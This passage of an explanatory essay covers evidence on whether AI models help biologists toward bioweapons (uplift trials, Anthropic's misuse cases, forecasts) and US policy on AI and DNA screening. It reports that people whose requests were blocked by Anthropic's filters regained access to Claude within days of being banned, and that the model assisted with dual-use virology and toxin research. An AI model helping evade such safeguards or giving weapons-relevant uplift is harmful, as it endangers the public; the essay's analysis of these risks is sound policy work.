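The virologists knew the work best, but their estimates were the least accurate. Jia and colleagues base part of their argument on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and people with that much experience may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

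### Trained biologists

*LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong group to measure. Experts start much closer to success, so AI should bring some of them to a dangerous level of ability well before it brings novices there. The case for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them.

The evidence about experts comes mostly from AI companies. A developer usually releases a model with a system card, a long document describing how it tested the model. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had up to 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Twelve used Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards removed, ten used an older model, and six had only the internet. Graders checked the plans for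 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the older model, Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best plan had two critical failures. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write plans on its own, they were about as good as the ones the biologists wrote with its help.

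Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to judge how much the model would help someone develop a weapon. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought it helped most in the fields they knew least, although one pointed out that those are also the fields where an expert is least likely to spot its mistakes.

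These results are good evidence that AI helps trained people plan, but with only six people in the internet group, they give little indication of how much it helps. They are even less informative about experts doing laboratory work, for whom nobody appears to have published a trial comparable to Active Site's. The METR post calls for pilots of such studies but says they will be harder to run, partly because teams of experts are harder to recruit.

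Anthropic's judgements grew less reassuring over 2026. The company uses two thresholds, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In June, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic technical training make known weapons but still could not replace the rarest experts.

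Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run larger trials with people, develop new tests with outside groups and commission independent risk assessments. A company may like its models to sound powerful, but these findings also have a downside for Anthropic, which restricts its products because of them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its newest model comes in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Findings about what the model can do without safeguards therefore don't describe what an ordinary customer would get from it.

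### From assistance to attack

None of these trials could show whether anyone would use such help to attack people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence from the company's own customers. It includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, which Anthropic found and tried to stop by banning the accounts.

In the most worrying case, a scientist asked for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked those requests, but the people running the service that relayed them regained access to Claude within days of being banned. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to new hosts. The filters confined that person to Anthropic's weakest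 models, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, Claude took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how viruses evade immunity. The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms. The researchers described those projects largely as a search for medicines, and Claude helped with them mostly unimpeded.

Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. It said the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats assisted by Claude. All five cases involved research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversary states, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't test its suspicions.

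The cases suggest that trained researchers are also a concern, perhaps a bigger one than the lone amateur of the 2023 warnings. The people Anthropic caught were trained, several had state support, and they wanted help with research they were already equipped to do. AI can probably help such people more easily than it could help Active Site's undergraduates. But governments have had weapons scientists for a long time, and these cases don't show that AI has made any government more willing to use the weapons those scientists make.

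The available estimates of the chance of an actual catastrophe are informed guesses. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The definition covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, with or without AI. Before the forecasters knew the Active Site result, their median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the result, the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest made no change.

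The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, their median estimate of the annual outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They therefore still considered a catastrophe unlikely in any given year, even if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory.

They did not expect an uplift that large soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core workflow in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the 2025 failures began with bad advice. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

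## What the message achieved in Washington

Officials acted on the warning about AI and bioweapons before anyone had run a good test of it. By December 2026, the warning had reached two administrations and senators of both parties. The White House had set firm rules on synthetic DNA for federally funded scientists, but Congress had not passed a DNA screening law. Federal oversight of AI models, which lapsed in 2025, returned in 2026 mainly because officials feared hacking.

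### Who listened

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into the office building next to the West Wing. It held a dozen test tubes containing the unassembled ingredients of a dangerous pathogen, which a chatbot had helped to choose. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described the briefing, and Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* credited it with alerting White House officials to the danger. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing models for Anthropic, which let him brief the government on his findings. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied the DNA. Bloomberg identified the chatbot as Anthropic's Claude, but *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* says Esvelt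 asked ChatGPT.

In *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), a chemist who blogs as Chemjobber wrote, "God it's easy to fool non-scientists," because synthetic DNA in a tube is a long way from a working virus. This is a fair objection to treating the box as evidence of uplift. The box was better evidence of how easily someone could buy the DNA, although suppliers would probably approve an MIT professor more readily than a stranger.

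Casagrande was more careful in his written statement to Schumer's Senate forum on AI that December (Casagrande 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*). He wrote that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison to establish how much the models would help an attacker. His main argument was that the models were improving. Older versions had done significantly worse on his firm's questions, so he expected the next generation to make fewer mistakes. He added that if his team had done the study a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low.

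The best-documented person to bring this message to the Senate was Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he wrote in April 2023 that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. In September he testified to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee about existential risks from AI, prominently including biosecurity threats. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney was responding to several witnesses and to AI in general, so it is unclear how much biological risk contributed to his alarm.

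Senator Rounds was more specific, naming biological war as the scenario that kept him up at night. But Bordelon's December article, which also ran as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that Rounds was unwilling to significantly slow American AI companies while Chinese ones raced ahead.

Other people quoted in the same article doubted that the campaign was working. Robin Hanson had heard rumours that the advocates were "having trouble getting through" because they asked for huge changes, while Washington expects modest, concrete requests. This is hearsay, and the criticism applies better to calls to pause AI than to warnings about pathogens. An unnamed AI and biosecurity researcher said that "scary hyperbole" could impress a policymaker for two meetings, but that the subject then faded unless the advocate proposed something to do about it.

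Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, made much the same demand a year later. As co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, and that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". By then IBM, Meta and others were lobbying hard against strict rules. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, called licensing "the wrong path". Even Senator Young, who had hosted a Horizon biosecurity fellow, said that people who learned more about the models grew more comfortable with what the government had already done.

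A biological attack is a better answer to Lieu's question than most fears about AI, because it is a specific harm with specific places to intervene. One of the most obvious is the sale of DNA, but a bill on DNA sales need not mention AI.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023, six weeks after Alstott testified. The order defined the models of most concern partly by the harm they might do. Its first example was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was a model that enabled powerful cyberattacks, and the third was a model that escaped human control through deception. The tests that Amodei proposed in July covered a similar range of risks.

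The order also addressed biology in its reporting requirements for AI developers and its security reviews of federal data, and it included separate provisions on DNA synthesis. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* said readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an order about AI, and described its inclusion as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern.

RAND helped write the order, and Jason Matheny acknowledged its help days before Biden signed. Much of the public detail is in a hostile letter that Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny in September 2024. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, which covers safety and security. Cruz also wrote that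 the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony.

This is the clearest case of the network shaping federal policy, and the evidence for that is strong, but it is weaker evidence that the testimony persuaded anybody. RAND may already have been advising the White House when Alstott testified, in which case he was recommending to senators what his colleagues were helping to draft. Matheny and Alstott had also both worked in the Biden White House, so officials there had reason to call them regardless of who funded RAND. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions.

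Cruz accused the administration of using AI safety as a cover for censorship, and RAND of close ties to companies that would benefit from the order. His complaint had little to do with pathogens. In other letters that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he told federal agencies that AI fellows might be serving their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. The network's money and placements had become an argument against the policies it supported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this argument may not have been decisive, because Republicans disliked the order on several other grounds.

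The Biden administration continued to raise the risk. In a May 2024 speech on bioterrorism, Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security, warned about what language models might enable people with less scientific training to do (Sherwood-Randall, 2024). That October, a national security memorandum called for a roadmap for classified evaluations, which had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024).

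### How DNA screening outlasted the order

Requirements to screen DNA orders fared better under Trump than requirements for AI developers. The Biden administration's 2024 screening framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace it within about three months. The biosecurity items in his AI Action Plan, released that July, dealt mainly with DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes two of them, a condition tying federal funding to screening and a plan for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

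The August deadline passed with no new framework. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story, reported a likely reason, the loss of White House biosecurity staff. Biden's White House had built a biosecurity team of as many as 30 people, according to three former officials. Under Trump the team shrank until at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The people filling in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The administration also removed everyone from the White House pandemic office, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. A White House official did not address the staffing questions but said the administration was strengthening a Biden policy that it considered inadequate.

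Advocates of the bioweapons message can hardly be blamed for these cuts, but the cuts show that official attention to a risk can achieve little. The administration talked about AI and pathogens at the United Nations and in its Action Plan while losing the people who would have had to write the rules.

In June 2026 Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA and RNA suppliers screen their orders and keep records of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported that two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had organised the letter. Dozens of experts in the life sciences and national security also signed. The letter looks a little self-serving because the AI executives were asking Congress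 to regulate a different industry, but DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience signed it too, and both Amodei and Altman had asked for rules on their own products in 2023.

The White House issued its policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

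The policy does not bind private laboratories that take no federal money, or suppliers that sell only to them. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later president could rewrite the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science, reports that Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that screening was one tool among many, and wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

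Only Congress can cover the rest of the market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a screening bill early in 2026. By mid-November NTI was hoping for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

| Measure | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 executive order | AI models and DNA orders | Revoked January 2025 |
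| White House policy of November 2026 | DNA orders by federally funded buyers | Issued; full effect October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | DNA orders more widely | Not law as of 12 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation of leading companies' AI models | Before Congress in September 2026 |
| Web of Biological Data Act, AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and Scale Biology Act | Biology and biological data | Before Congress in September 2026 |

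### What happened to rules for AI models

The last two rows of the table are bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) reported that the company backed all three biology bills as ways to stop AI from accelerating the threat of bioweapons and synthetic viruses. Judging by their names, at least two of them are about organising biological data, which is quite different from restricting a chatbot.

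OpenAI also backed a key clause of the FRONTIER Act, which would make leading AI companies hire independent evaluators to assess the safety of their models. A week earlier, it had asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting and evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These requests come much closer to what Amodei wanted in 2023, but they cover far more than biology, and Congress had not acted on them when OpenAI endorsed the clause.

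The executive branch acted sooner, but in response to hacking risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Trump's officials came to support overseeing unreleased models in spring 2026, after a new generation of them proved able to hack into computer networks. The White House issued an executive order on AI at the start of June. In the biodefence newsletter *Five Things*, Matt (2026) described a week of "flip-flopping" over whether there would be an order. OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies held briefings on biological risk that summer. Officials had heard warnings about bioweapons for three years before spring 2026, so the warnings had evidently not been enough by themselves.

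So far, the message has done more for rules on DNA orders than for rules on AI models. That may satisfy people who mainly fear pathogens, but it is a poor result for Soares or anyone who used pathogens to introduce the subject of superintelligence, because screening DNA orders does nothing to keep a powerful model under control.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Even the progress on DNA synthesis screening may owe less to the AI argument than it appears. Suppliers were screening orders voluntarily before chatbots existed. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the political momentum to several sources, including national security concerns shared by both parties, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. Suppliers that already screen also have a commercial interest in a mandate, since they compete with firms that don't pay for screening.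 COVID may also have contributed. Trump's May 2025 order was mostly about risky research on pathogens, and his administration embraces the theory that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory doing such research.

There was certainly a campaign. The Institute for Progress published a strategy for securing the DNA supply chain in the same month as the executives' letter. The biosecurity group Sentinel Bio described it in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). One of its goals for 2030 is for more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers. In their letter, the executives gave AI as the reason to act and warned that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might erode.

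On a cautious reading, the AI argument made an old proposal more urgent and brought it some famous supporters. What happened to the measures in Biden's order fits this reading. The bioweapons warning was used to support both the reporting rules for AI developers and the DNA provisions, but only the DNA provisions had an industry willing to accept them and support from both parties. Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, but by May he had told officials to write new DNA rules, which did not appear until November 2026. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two cases and the president changed partway through.

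### Whether other concerns lost out

In October 2023, Representative Foushee complained that dramatic risks were rising above "concrete, tangible concerns" such as bias, privacy and disinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms or as a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

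This is good evidence that hearing about one danger doesn't make people forget another, but it is weaker evidence about Congress. A survey respondent can worry about two dangers without neglecting either, while a senator has at most one AI staffer and only a limited number of bills can reach a vote. Reading a few headlines is also very different from months of briefings by people whose salaries depend on the subject. The headlines were about AI catastrophe in general, so a warning confined to bioweapons might have a different effect.

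Lieu said in late 2023 that very few of the tech-funded groups that came to see him asked him to regulate biased facial recognition, and that he thought they should. If his account is accurate, the lobbying was lopsided. But it displaced a facial recognition law only if Congress would otherwise have passed one, and nobody has shown that it would have.

The policies show little sign that biological risk crowded out other concerns. Biden's order included biological provisions alongside commitments on civil rights, privacy and workers, and Trump revoked the whole order. Three years after the order was issued, Bill Gates sent the incoming Congress an open letter that warned of a "large-scale bioterrorism attack", as quoted in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026). The letter has seven steps, according to *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step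 AI plan* (Marsano, 2026). Job losses, safety tests for powerful models and the protection of children each get their own step, while biological threats share the last one with cyberattacks.
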